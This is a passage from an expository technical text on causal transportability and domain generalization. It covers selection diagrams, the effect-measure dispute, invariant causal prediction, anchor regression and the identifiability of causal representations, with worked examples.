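The comparison is uneven, as Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge, because only their method received the diagram. Anyone who knew that colour was the unstable part could have removed it and reached the same 25%. Their method should be more useful when the unstable part is harder to remove, but this experiment does not test that.

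Developers can also use bounds to identify which predictors are safe. In a simulated example, one classifier had error rates of 1% and 2% in the two source populations and 50% in the target, with an estimated worst case of 90%. A second classifier used only the label's causes and had an error rate of 20% in all three populations. A third used an effect of the label, and its error rate was at most 5% in each population.

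### The dispute over effect heterogeneity

Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, object that selection diagrams require too much of an analyst, who must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations to transport an effect by reweighting. Medical researchers usually make a weaker assumption, that an effect measure such as the risk ratio is the same in both populations. They then need to account only for the variables that influence the size of the effect on that scale.

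Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of a trial that finds no effect of homeopathy on heart disease. Unmeasured causes of heart disease differ between the trial's population and a new one, so the selection node S points at the outcome and the diagram gives no prediction. Yet most people would expect homeopathy to do nothing there too. Huitfeldt and colleagues argue that selection diagrams leave out how people's outcomes with the treatment relate to the same people's outcomes without it.

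They propose transporting that relation directly, using two probabilities: that a person who would have the outcome without treatment would also have it with treatment, and that a person who would avoid the outcome without treatment would also avoid it with treatment. These probabilities can stay the same when the baseline risk changes.

Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, taken from Huitfeldt. In Los Angeles, 1% of the people not assigned to play die during the trial, compared with 17.5% of those who play. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. They ask what would happen if everyone in New York had to play.

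A diagram with only the game and death has an S pointing at death, so transport is impossible. Cinelli and Pearl add the two reasons why a player might die, poor health and bad luck with the revolver. S points only at health, health and luck are independent, and a person dies if their health fails or if they play and are unlucky. Given whether a person would have died anyway, the effect of playing no longer depends on the city. Among people who would otherwise have survived, the game kills

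(0.175 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 1/6

which is one chamber in six. In New York, 5% would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the other 95%, so the total is 20.8%. The choice of effect measure matters a great deal here. Assuming the same risk ratio in both cities would give 87.5%, and assuming the same risk difference would give 21.5%. The measure that carries over is the survival ratio, 82.5/99, which Huitfeldt and colleagues also recommend for treatments that only do harm.

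The calculation assumes that the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died, which is obvious for roulette but often not for a drug. Cinelli and Pearl show that the effect can still be bounded without this assumption, and in this case it lies between 16.8% and 20.8%. A second trial in a city with a different baseline risk would give a second equation, enough to find both probabilities without the assumption. A third trial would test whether the probabilities are the same everywhere.

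The two sides agree about the arithmetic. Huitfeldt and colleagues are right that the arrows of a selection diagram are not enough to determine the result for New York, which also depends on the "or" in the equation for death. Pearl and Bareinboim had already noted in 2014 that their theorems describe the worst case, and that assumptions about how causes combine would allow more results to carry over. Cinelli and Pearl's reply shows that analysts can include such assumptions in a structural causal model and use it to derive which measure is stable. For homeopathy, an analyst who believes that the remedy does nothing to anyone can delete its arrow to heart disease, and the risk with the remedy is then the new population's existing risk. But that belief comes from knowledge about homeopathy, since a trial could also find an average effect of zero if benefits and harms cancelled out.

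### Who can supply the diagram

Deciding what carries over requires knowing where the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this is more demanding than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, because it requires knowledge of two populations, but they consider it necessary for any justified transfer. The people most likely to know the differences are those familiar with how each population's data came about, such as technicians who know which machine each hospital uses. Huitfeldt and colleagues think the full set of differences is rarely known, except when researchers selected the participants from a complete list with known probabilities.

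Some errors in a diagram show up in the data. Suppose nobody in New York takes a new drug yet. If age is the only difference between the cities, New Yorkers must have the same risk as people of the same age in the trial's control group. A clear difference would mean that an arrow from S is missing. Huitfeldt and colleagues describe a similar check using a regression of the outcome on treatment, population and the other measured variables. If those variables account for all the differences and there is no confounding, the coefficient for population must be zero. They use this check mainly to show how strong the assumption is, and don't recommend it as a test.

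Passing such a check does not show that the treatment works the same way. Huitfeldt and colleagues mention the painkiller codeine, whose side effects may differ between Norway and Japan because variants of a gene involved in drug metabolism are more common in one country than the other. People who never take codeine might have the same risks in both countries, so comparing them would not reveal the difference. The language example has the same problem, since a figure of 52% with strong skills is consistent with a risk of either 0.16 or 0.22.

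An analyst who is unsure about the diagram can add the doubtful arrows and repeat the calculation. If the formula is still valid, the doubt doesn't matter. Otherwise, the analyst knows which assumption the answer depends on, and can measure the missing variable, report bounds, or run a small trial in the new population. For a predictor, a random sample of labelled cases from the new population serves the same purpose as the trial.

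## Choosing features whose relation to the label stays fixed

A developer who has no data from the new population can still choose which features the predictor uses. One common recommendation is to use only the label's causal parents, because the probability of the label given all its parents stays the same when other mechanisms change. But a stable relation can still be weak, so the recommendation needs a separate argument that the predictor will be accurate.

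### The worst-case argument

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) gives a worst-case argument for using an invariant set of features, meaning a set given which the label's distribution is the same in every environment. The label's parents are such a set if the data include all of them and nothing intervenes on the label's own mechanism. The paper proves that predicting the average label given the invariant features minimizes the worst-case squared error across all populations that keep this relation fixed, however else the features change.

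The proof compares this predictor with a rival that also uses other features:

1. Take any population that the assumption allows.
2. Build a second population from it by shuffling the other features among the cases, so that they carry no information about the label or the invariant features. The assumption allows this population too, because the relation between the label and the invariant features is the same.
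3. In the second population the other features are pure noise, so the rival cannot beat the average label given the invariant features.
4. The invariant predictor ignores the other features, so it has the same error in both populations.

For every population, there is therefore another where the rival's error is at least as large as the invariant predictor's error in the first. The argument depends on step 2. If a developer is sure that no real hospital will scramble the other features so thoroughly, this theorem gives no reason to drop them.

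The theorem also holds for invariant sets that include effects of the label. If the disease produces fever in the same way everywhere, exposure and fever together can be an invariant set, and the best predictor from both is optimal against the smaller class of changes that keep their joint relation to the disease fixed.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend the argument to hidden confounders. In their model the label is f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and the noise ξ, which averages zero, may depend on a hidden variable that also affects the features X. After an intervention on the features, another predictor g has the squared error

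E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

When g = f, the error is Var(ξ) under every intervention. An intervention that randomizes the features makes them independent of the hidden variable, so the last term is zero and no predictor can have an error below Var(ξ). If such an intervention is possible, f therefore has the lowest worst-case error. The same is true in linear models if interventions can make the features vary without limit in every direction, because the first term then grows faster than the last.

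Even when f is optimal, the training data may not be enough to learn it. If there is a hidden confounder, ordinary regression generally estimates a different function. If the new inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs, the data do not determine f there without a further assumption, such as that f continues in a straight line.

### How large the change has to be

A small example shows how much depends on the words "without limit". Let C be a cause of the label Y and E an effect of it:

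- Y = C + noise
- E = Y + noise

Both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The best prediction of Y from C and E is their average, (C + E)/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. Predicting Y from C alone gives an error of 1. If a change after training, such as a switch to a cheaper measuring device, adds noise of variance v to E, the error of the average rises to 0.5 + v/4, while the error from C alone stays at 1. Using C alone is better only if v exceeds 2, meaning the variance of the noise in E has more than tripled.

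A developer can also compromise by predicting C + w(E − C), where a weight of w = ½ gives the average of C and E, and w = 0 gives C alone. The error is (1 − w)² + w²(1 + v).

| Weight on the effect | No added noise | v = 2 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (best in training) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| ¼ | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0 (cause only) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If v can take any value up to a known limit V, the weight with the lowest worst-case error is 1/(2 + V). For V = 2 this is ¼. The weight approaches zero as V goes to infinity, so using only causes minimizes the worst-case error only when v has no upper limit.

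The relation between label and effect can also change in strength. If E = γY + noise, with γ = 1 in training and C of variance 1, the average error of (C + E)/2 over new populations is 0.5 + s²/2, where s is the standard deviation of γ around 1. Predicting from the cause alone does better on average only if s is greater than 1. If γ is normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1 would reverse the sign of the relation in about one population in six. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related result for a predictor trained on pooled data from several environments. The invariant predictor does at least as well on average if γ averages zero, and otherwise does better once γ varies enough.

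The compromise depends on guessing the limit correctly. Suppose a predictor has the lowest worst-case error for a set of interventions on the features. Christiansen and colleagues prove that its worst-case error within that set is never higher than the causal function's, but it can do worse than the causal function outside the set. In the example, the weight of ¼ predicts better than the cause alone until v reaches 6.

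### Dropping or cutting unstable mechanisms

A developer who knows the diagram can drop features until the remaining ones block every path between the environment and the label, but this can discard a lot of information. In the earlier example of lung cancer, chest pain and aspirin, smoking is unrecorded and each hospital has its own policy on giving aspirin to smokers.

Suppose half the patients smoke, and the risk of cancer is 30% for smokers and 10% for others, or 20% overall. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of patients without it have pain. Aspirin halves both rates. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of others, and a predictor trained there gives a patient with pain and aspirin a 58% probability of cancer. At a hospital that gives aspirin to 20% of smokers and 80% of others, the correct probability is 39%. Predictions from pain alone or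 aspirin alone also become wrong when the policy changes, so a developer who can only drop features has to drop both and predict 20% for everyone.

Subbaswamy and colleagues instead cut the unstable mechanism out of the calculation, in what they call the graph surgery estimator. It predicts as though an intervention had set the aspirin, so that taking it no longer carries any information about smoking:

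P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Both factors on the right are the same at every hospital in the example. For a patient on aspirin, the result is 50% with pain and 14% without. The 50% is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second, but it does not depend on either hospital's policy and still takes the patient's pain into account.

The calculation is reliable only if the diagram is correct. Some patients may have an unrecorded injury that causes pain and leads a doctor to prescribe aspirin. The records then do not determine how aspirin affects pain, so the developer has to drop pain as well. A developer who doesn't know about the injury will still get a number from the formula, but it will vary with the hospital's policy.

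### Searching several environments for invariant features

Without a diagram, a developer can look for invariance in data from several environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use it to find the label's parents. A fast version of their method, invariant causal prediction, works like this:

1. For each subset of the features, including the empty one, fit one linear regression to the data from all environments.
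2. Test whether the regression's errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. Reject the subset if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 5%.
3. Return the features that belong to every subset that passed.

If the set of true parents passes the test, the intersection of all passing sets contains only true parents. A valid test at the 5% level passes the true set at least 95% of the time, so the probability that every returned feature is a parent is at least 95%. This guarantee holds even with thousands of tests, because it depends only on the test of the true set. It requires that no environment changes the label's mechanism and, in the basic version, that no hidden confounder links the label to its parents.

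The method often returns only some of the parents. In a linear Gaussian model, it can find all of them if each feature has a separate environment in which an intervention changes only that feature. In some diagrams, one well-placed intervention is enough. Peters and colleagues compared the method with six others in 100 simulated settings. It had the highest rate of finding exactly the right parents in 23 settings, while LiNGAM, a method that uses non-Gaussian noise, had the highest rate in 54. But Peters and colleagues' method kept its rate of false inclusions to about 5% or less, while every other method reached 40% or more in some settings.

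Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also test every subset, but they aim to predict well rather than to find causes, so they keep the subset with the lowest validation error among those that pass. The table applies both methods to the example with C and E, assuming two environments and unlimited data.

| What differs between the environments | Subsets that pass | Invariant causal prediction returns | Lowest-error search returns |
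|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | Nothing | C and E |
| The mean of C | C; C and E | C | C and E |
| The noise in E | The empty set; C | Nothing | C |
| Both of these | C | C | C |
| The label's mechanism (Y shifts by a constant) | None | Nothing | A fallback |

When the environments are the same, invariant causal prediction does not identify any causes. This is correct, but a predictor with no features is useless. The lowest-error search keeps every feature and becomes ordinary regression. Small datasets have a similar effect, because the test is weak and almost every subset passes.

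The second row is more dangerous for prediction, for the same reason as in the earlier case where the training hospitals happened to share an imaging protocol. E passes because its mechanism was the same in both training environments, and the search keeps it because it lowers the error. No training data can test whether that mechanism will stay the same. For cautious uses, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest reporting the predictions of every subset that passed, to show where they disagree.

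For cases where no subset passes, they describe falling back on predicting the average label or using the subset with the largest p-value. A more serious problem arises when the true parents fail the test but another subset passes, because invariant causal prediction may then return a feature that is not a parent. Peters and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the method will still, with high probability, return only direct or indirect causes of the label.

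The developer also has to define the environments without using the label or anything it affects. Splitting patients into those who cough and those who don't would change the relation between the disease and its causes within each group, so the true parents would fail the test.

Testing every subset becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since 10 features have 1,024 subsets and 30 have more than a billion. Both papers suggest first selecting a few promising features with ordinary regression methods. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also propose a greedy search that adds or removes one feature at a time, but it has no theoretical guarantee. Invariant risk minimization, one of the methods in the earlier tests on coloured digits, extends the search from given features to learned ones.

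### Using unlabelled data from the new population

Unlabelled data from the new population can support part of the assumption that the developer cannot test with training data. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to find features given which the label is independent of the environment. The developer does not need to know the causal diagram or which mechanisms changed. Because the data from the new population have no labels, the developer has to deduce this independence from other relations in the data.

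Suppose a chemical causes a disease, which in turn causes fever. In the labelled data, the risk of disease is 50% for exposed people and 10% for others, and fever occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. Fever is therefore present in 55% of exposed people and 27% of others. In the new population, more people are exposed, but the fever rates in the two groups are still 55% and 27%. If the risk of disease for exposed people had fallen to 30%, their fever rate would have fallen to 41%. The unchanged fever rates suggest that the risk given exposure is also unchanged, so exposure is safe to use as a feature for predicting the disease.

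We can even infer the causal directions from the labelled data. Exposure and fever are associated overall but independent among people with the same disease status, so the disease is not a collider between them. If the disease caused the exposure, or a hidden factor caused both, exposure would be a collider between the environment and that cause, so the fever rate among people with the same exposure would differ between the populations.

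This deduction relies on faithfulness, so it can fail when effects cancel. The fever rates would also be unchanged if the risks had fallen to 46% and 3% while fever among people without the disease had risen from 20% to 25%. The method would then wrongly approve exposure. If the fever rates do change, the unlabelled data in this example do not show whether the disease or the fever has a new mechanism, and the developer cannot confirm that any feature is safe.

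### Anchor regression for shifts of limited size

Dropping features is often too drastic when a developer expects moderate shifts, similar to past ones but somewhat larger. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) instead adjusts the coefficients of a linear predictor. The method requires an anchor A, a variable such as the hospital or the experimental batch, which shifts the other variables in training but is not influenced by them. The anchor has to be recorded only in the training data.

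Write R = Y − bX for the error of a predictor with coefficient b, where all variables have mean zero. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimizes

E[(R − E[R | A])²] + γ · E[(E[R | A])²]

When the anchor is the hospital, E[R | A] is the average error at each hospital. The first term measures how much errors vary within hospitals, and the second measures how far the hospitals' averages are from zero. The parameter γ sets how heavily the second counts:

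- γ = 0 ignores differences between hospitals and fits only the variation within them.
- γ = 1 is ordinary least squares.
- As γ goes to infinity, the result approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only the variation that the anchor causes. It gives the causal coefficient if the anchor affects the label only through X and is independent of any hidden confounder.

The parameter γ also sets the size of the future shifts that the method protects against. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear structural causal model, the objective equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. With a single anchor, these shifts act in the same direction as the anchor did in training and are at most √γ times as large as its typical effect. Choosing γ = 5 therefore protects against shifts up to about 2.2 times that size.

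In their example, the anchor is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden confounder, and H and the noise terms have variance 1:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because a high X also suggests a high H. In the new population, a shift of size t replaces A in the equation for X. The table gives the mean squared errors that follow from these equations.

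| γ | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 19.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Infinity (causal) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient gives the same error at every shift, but least squares has lower error for shifts smaller than 2, and anchor regression with γ = 5 has lower error for shifts smaller than about 3.5. We cannot tell from the training data how large future shifts will be, so choosing γ requires a judgement about the new population.

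The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. If the shift acts on the hidden confounder H instead of on X, the error is 5 + 4t² with the causal coefficient and 3.2 + 1.8t² with least squares, so the causal coefficient is worse at every size of shift. The worst-case theorems do not cover this shift, because it changes the noise in the label as well as the features. Anchor regression can protect against shifts in H or in the label, but only if the anchor moved those variables in training. A developer who uses the hospital as the anchor gets no guarantee against a change over time that moves the data in a direction in which the hospitals did not differ.

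## Learning causal variables from images, text and other raw data

The methods for choosing features assume that the features are already separate, like the columns for smoking and fever in a patient's record. A chest X-ray has only pixels, and no single pixel has a stable causal relation to a disease, because the same spot on the lung falls on different pixels depending on where the patient stands. Text has the same problem, since doctors can describe one finding in many ways.

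Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe the task of finding better variables. They write an observation X, such as an image, as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

where S₁ to Sₙ are unobserved causal variables, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light, and G is the unknown function that turns them into pixels. A learner that sees only X has to work out the variables, the causal diagram that links them, and the mechanism behind each one. It can't take these one at a time. Whether S₁ causes S₂ depends on what the two stand for, and two sets of variables can describe the same images equally well but have different diagrams.

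### The case for causal variables

The hope of better generalization rests largely on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that a small change in a distribution usually alters only a few of its causal mechanisms. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a moving finger makes a cube fall. Many pixels change, but the only intervention is on the finger, and the cube falls according to the same physics as before. Similarly, a new camera angle can change every pixel while changing only one mechanism.

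If the hypothesis is right, a system that represents the causal variables can keep every mechanism that did not change and relearn only the others. In the toy clinic, exchanging the imaging equipment changed p(t | h), which consists of two probabilities, one for each hospital. A learner that knows the diagram needs to re-estimate only those two, whereas the joint distribution of the clinic's five yes/no variables has 31 free probabilities. Schölkopf and colleagues also expect parts of a model to be reusable across tasks. For example, a vision system that can factor out brightness needs only one face recognizer, instead of one for every lighting condition.

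The hypothesis is weakest for large changes. A new hospital may have different machines, staff and patients all at once. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, argue that several mechanisms may change together in real environments, and that theories should allow for this. The hypothesis also depends on counting changes among the right variables, which a learner given only pixels does not have yet.

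### Why more unlabelled data is not enough

Even two independent variables can be impossible to recover. Suppose two sources, s₁ and s₂, each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a device records them after a rotation by an unknown angle θ:

x₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ

x₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

The joint density of the sources is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

It depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin. A rotation preserves distances and areas, so x₁² + x₂² = s₁² + s₂², and the density of the recorded data is

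p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2)

The angle does not appear in this formula, so every angle fits the data equally well, however many cases there are. But different angles imply different source values. For the recorded point (1, 1), an analyst who assumes no rotation concludes that both sources equal 1, while one who assumes 45° concludes that s₁ is 1.41 and s₂ is 0.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that classical factor analysis has the same problem. With linear mixing, the sources become identifiable if they are not Gaussian. For instance, two uniform sources fill a square, and rotating it by 45° gives a diamond, a change that can be detected in the data. Rotating the square by 90° leaves it looking the same, so the order and signs of the sources remain unknown. Independent component analysis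 recovers sources in this way, and it still works if one source is Gaussian.

Images are not linear mixtures, and when the mixing is nonlinear, knowing that the sources are non-Gaussian is no longer enough to identify them. Any two measurements, such as height and weight, can be converted into independent sources in more than one way. If we replace weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentile has the same uniform distribution at every height, so it is independent of height, and together with height it still determines weight. Height and this percentile therefore qualify as independent sources, but so do weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit this construction to Darmois in 1952. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions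 if the mixing function is unrestricted.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a version of this result for neural networks trained to separate the factors behind an image. In a disentangled representation, changing one true factor changes only one coordinate. The paper proved that for any set of independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same joint distribution in which every new factor depends on every old one.

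This can happen with two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose we convert each to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45°, and convert back. The pair (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 1), then (−0.71, 0.71), then (0.24, 0.76). The new factors are again uniform and independent, and a suitably adjusted G turns them into exactly the same images. A method whose output is disentangled with respect to the old factors is completely entangled with respect to the new ones, and the images don't show which set is real.

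Locatello and colleagues stress that this doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that can be exploited with the right assumptions. But someone has to supply those assumptions. They trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to identify the good ones without labels.

### What a second environment adds

Data from a second environment can reveal the angle in the example with two Gaussian sources. Suppose the rotation is 45° in both environments, so that

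x₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

x₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

In the second environment, s₁ has variance 4 and s₂ still has variance 1. Each recorded variable then has variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the eigenvectors are the two diagonals, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. The diagonals are the directions in which s₁ and s₂ move the data, and the eigenvalues are the variances of the sources. The learner can now compute s₁ as (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and s₂ as (x₂ − x₁)/√2, apart from their order and signs. It could not do this in the first environment because every direction was an eigenvector there.

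The calculation works for any invertible linear mixing, because the learner can first rescale the data so that the first environment's covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which leaves only a rotation to find. Counting equations gives the same answer. One covariance matrix supplies only three numbers for the four unknown mixing coefficients, but two matrices supply six, enough for the four coefficients and the two new variances. The change must affect the sources differently, however. If both variances had risen to 4, every direction would still have been an eigenvector.

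The same change also helps when the mixing is nonlinear. Let x be any smooth, invertible function of the sources. The density of x is the density of the sources divided by a factor for how much the function stretches space at that point. The factor is the same in both environments, so it cancels when we compare them:

log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = (3/8) · s₁² − log 2

The left side depends only on the observed data, and a domain classifier like the one used for importance weighting can estimate it. Suppose both environments supply equal numbers of cases, and the classifier gives a case an 80% probability of coming from the second environment. The density ratio for that case is 4, so s₁ must be 2.35 or −2.35. The sign of s₁ can't be determined because the equation contains only its square. A third environment in which only the variance of s₂ changes would reveal s₂ in the same way.

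If an environment changes both sources, the comparison gives a weighted sum of their squares. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the general proof. If there are more environments than sources, and the environments vary enough, the learner can recover the squares up to a linear mixture and then separate them with linear independent component analysis.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* and later work allow any recorded variable to serve as the environment, provided that the sources are independent given that variable and their distributions change enough with it. The variable could be a period of time, a patient in a medical study or a country in an international one. Time series can help even when no such variable is recorded. If the sources are independent of each other at every time delay as well as at the same moment, the learner has many more conditions for testing a proposed set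 of sources.

### Other kinds of extra data

Researchers have proved similar theorems for several kinds of data. The table gives the usual pattern, though individual theorems add technical conditions.

| Extra data | Main assumption | What can be recovered | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded auxiliary variable | The sources are independent given this variable and change enough with it | Each source | Order, and a transformation of each source |
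| Pairs of views | The content stays the same and everything else varies | The content as a whole | How the content divides into variables |
| Interventions on single latent variables | Some environment changes each variable's mechanism | The variables and their diagram | Order and scale, and sometimes mixing with causes |
| Sparse changes | Few variables change at a time, in enough different combinations | The variables that change separately | Order, and a transformation of each variable |

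*Paired views.* Suppose each case has two recordings with the same content, s₁, but independently drawn styles, s₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ equals √2 · s₁, so it is the same in both recordings, while every other direction differs between them. This identifies the content even though both sources are Gaussian.

The argument extends to nonlinear mixing. If a representation is the same for both views whatever their style, it can depend only on the content. If it also keeps as much information as possible, it must be an invertible function of the content. *Self-supervised learning with data augmentations provably isolates content from style* (2021) gives a general theorem of this kind.

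Developers usually create the second view themselves, by cropping or recolouring an image. Content then means whatever their edits leave unchanged. If no edit removes the tag on a scan, the tag counts as content, even if its relation to the disease is spurious. If the edits change colour and the label depends on colour, the representation discards a useful feature.

*Sparse changes.* Suppose instead that only one source changes between the two recordings, sometimes s₁ and sometimes s₂. Each difference between recordings then lies along one of the two diagonals, which are the mixing directions. The learner can find these directions by searching for the coordinate system in which the fewest coordinates change. Schölkopf and colleagues cite a proof by Locatello and colleagues that sparse changes are sufficient given suitable training data, but add that what can be separated depends on which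 changes occur. If two hospitals always differ in both machine and protocol, the learner can recover machine and protocol only as a block.

### Separating variables that cause one another

Most of these results so far concern independent sources, but causal variables often depend on each other. Forks and knives tend to appear together, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, yet a good representation should treat them as separate objects. Methods that look for independent sources find the noise terms of a structural causal model instead of its variables. Suppose that

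- Z₁ := N₁
- Z₂ := Z₁ + N₂

A method that separates independent sources returns the noise terms N₁ and N₂. It treats the step from these terms to Z₁ and Z₂ as part of the function that produces the pixels, so it does not recover the causal diagram.

Interventions on the latent variables can recover the diagram, but how precisely they recover the variables depends on the kind of intervention. A hard intervention makes a variable independent of its causal parents, while a soft one changes the mechanism without removing their influence. Consider a false variable that adds some multiple c of Z₁ to Z₂:

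Z₂* = Z₂ + c·Z₁

If a soft intervention changes the assignment to Z₂ := 2Z₁ + N₂, then Z₂* becomes (2 + c)·Z₁ + N₂. This also looks like a change in a single mechanism, so the data can't determine c. A hard intervention that sets Z₂ := N₂ makes the true Z₂ independent of Z₁, but Z₂* still depends on Z₁ unless c is zero, so the learner can reject every version with nonzero c.

Ng and colleagues compare theorems by Squires, Varici, Ahuja, Zhang and their colleagues on soft interventions. None of the theorems in the following table requires the learner to know which variables an intervention affected. A surrounding parent of a variable is a causal parent that is also a parent of all the variable's children.

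| Theorem | Causal model | Mixing | Mechanisms changed per environment | Each variable recovered | Diagram recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues (2023) | Linear | Linear | One | Mixed with its ancestors | Only who is upstream of whom |
| Varici and colleagues (2024) | Nonlinear | Linear | One | Mixed with surrounding parents | All |
| Ahuja and colleagues (2023) | Variables of limited range | Polynomial | One | Separately | All |
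| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | General | General | One or several | Mixed with certain neighbours | Links, without most directions |
| Ng and colleagues | Additive noise | General | One or several | Mixed with surrounding parents | All |

The difference between ancestors and surrounding parents matters in a chain where age affects a disease and the disease affects fever. If each variable may be mixed with its ancestors, the recovered "fever" may contain age and disease, and the recovered "disease" may contain age. If only surrounding parents may be mixed in, the recovered "fever" may still contain disease, but neither recovered variable contains age, because age is not a direct cause of fever.

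Hard interventions give stronger results under weaker assumptions about the causal model. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) allow general causal models and general mixing, but their theorem uses coupled interventions, where the learner knows which environments changed the same variable. Ng and colleagues prove that for interventions on single variables, knowing this is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from their names. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) assume a linear Gaussian causal model but allow nonlinear mixing and do not require known targets. But hard interventions are often unavailable. In genetics, for example, RNA interference usually reduces a gene's activity without cutting it off from the genes that regulate it.

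### Weaker assumptions in recent work

The theorem of Ng and colleagues drops most restrictions on the environments. Their proof relies on a property of variables that have no effects of their own in the diagram. With additive Gaussian noise, a variable Z with causal parents P contributes

−(Z − f(P))² / 2σ²

to the log density, apart from a constant. If Z has no children, it appears nowhere else, so the curvature of the log density in the direction of Z is always −1/σ², whatever values the other variables take. A variable with children also appears inside their functions, and if these are nonlinear, the curvature usually varies. The learner can therefore work backwards through the diagram:

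1. Recover which variables are directly linked, from how the distribution changes between environments.
2. Find a variable whose curvature does not depend on the others, and place it last.
3. Mark the variables linked to it as its causal parents.
4. Remove it and repeat.

In return, the theorem requires many environments. For a chain of three latent variables, one of its two main conditions requires at least 2 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 environments, where the middle 2 is the number of links in the chain. Another condition requires more. The environments must also differ enough, in a precise sense, at every value of the latent variables. A developer with data from three hospitals can't meet these conditions, and a developer with data from thirty would find them hard to check. Ng and colleagues tested the theory in simulations.

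Some papers from 2026 gain precision by assuming more about the variables. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) considers hidden causes with discrete values, such as whether a pupil has learned a skill. Its strict condition requires each cause to have at least two observed items that depend on it alone, such as two test questions that need only that skill. This is easier to satisfy when there are many items.

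*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) assumes linear mixing, a known causal diagram and known intervention targets. It notes that under linear mixing, the causal variables can be recovered only up to order and scale unless more is assumed about them. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a coarser result, recovery by blocks, in which each block of learned coordinates matches a block of true variables, but the variables inside a block may be mixed in any invertible way.

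### How much of the causal model a predictor needs

Recovery by blocks is often enough for prediction. Suppose the label depends on c₁, and the learner recovers c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂ instead of c₁ and c₂. A predictor trained on both coordinates can compute c₁ as half their sum. If c₁ and c₂ both have stable relations to the label, the developer does not need to separate them.

Mixing is harmful when the developer wants to drop one of the mixed variables. Suppose a patient's age affects lung density, and the learner recovers density plus half of age (in standardized units) instead of density itself. Because the relation between age and the label varies between hospitals, the developer drops age and predicts from this "density" alone. At a hospital where patients are two units older, the recovered "density" is one unit higher even when the true density is the same. A predictor that also had age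 could correct for this by subtracting half of it, but the developer has dropped age.

Schölkopf and colleagues concede that full recovery may often be unreasonable, and suggest learning only the variables that matter for a set of tasks. Predicting under a known kind of shift can require even less, only a representation with an invariant relation to the label. Full recovery is easier to justify when a system must plan interventions, because planning requires identifying which variable an intervention changes and predicting its other effects.

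Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, learn an invariant representation without recovering the latent variables or being told the causal structure. They consider three structures, each with its own condition:

- If the label causes the inputs, the representation should be independent of the environment among cases with the same label.
- If the inputs cause the label and a confounder acts through the features, the label should be independent of the environment given the representation.
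- If a confounder affects both the label and some of the features, the representation should be independent of the environment outright.

The method measures how badly the representation violates each condition and gives the most weight to the condition it violates least. It must also train for accurate prediction, because a representation that is the same for every case would satisfy two of the conditions perfectly. Behnam and Wang argue that only the right condition can be met without discarding useful information, and they prove that the method identifies the right structure if the environments vary enough.

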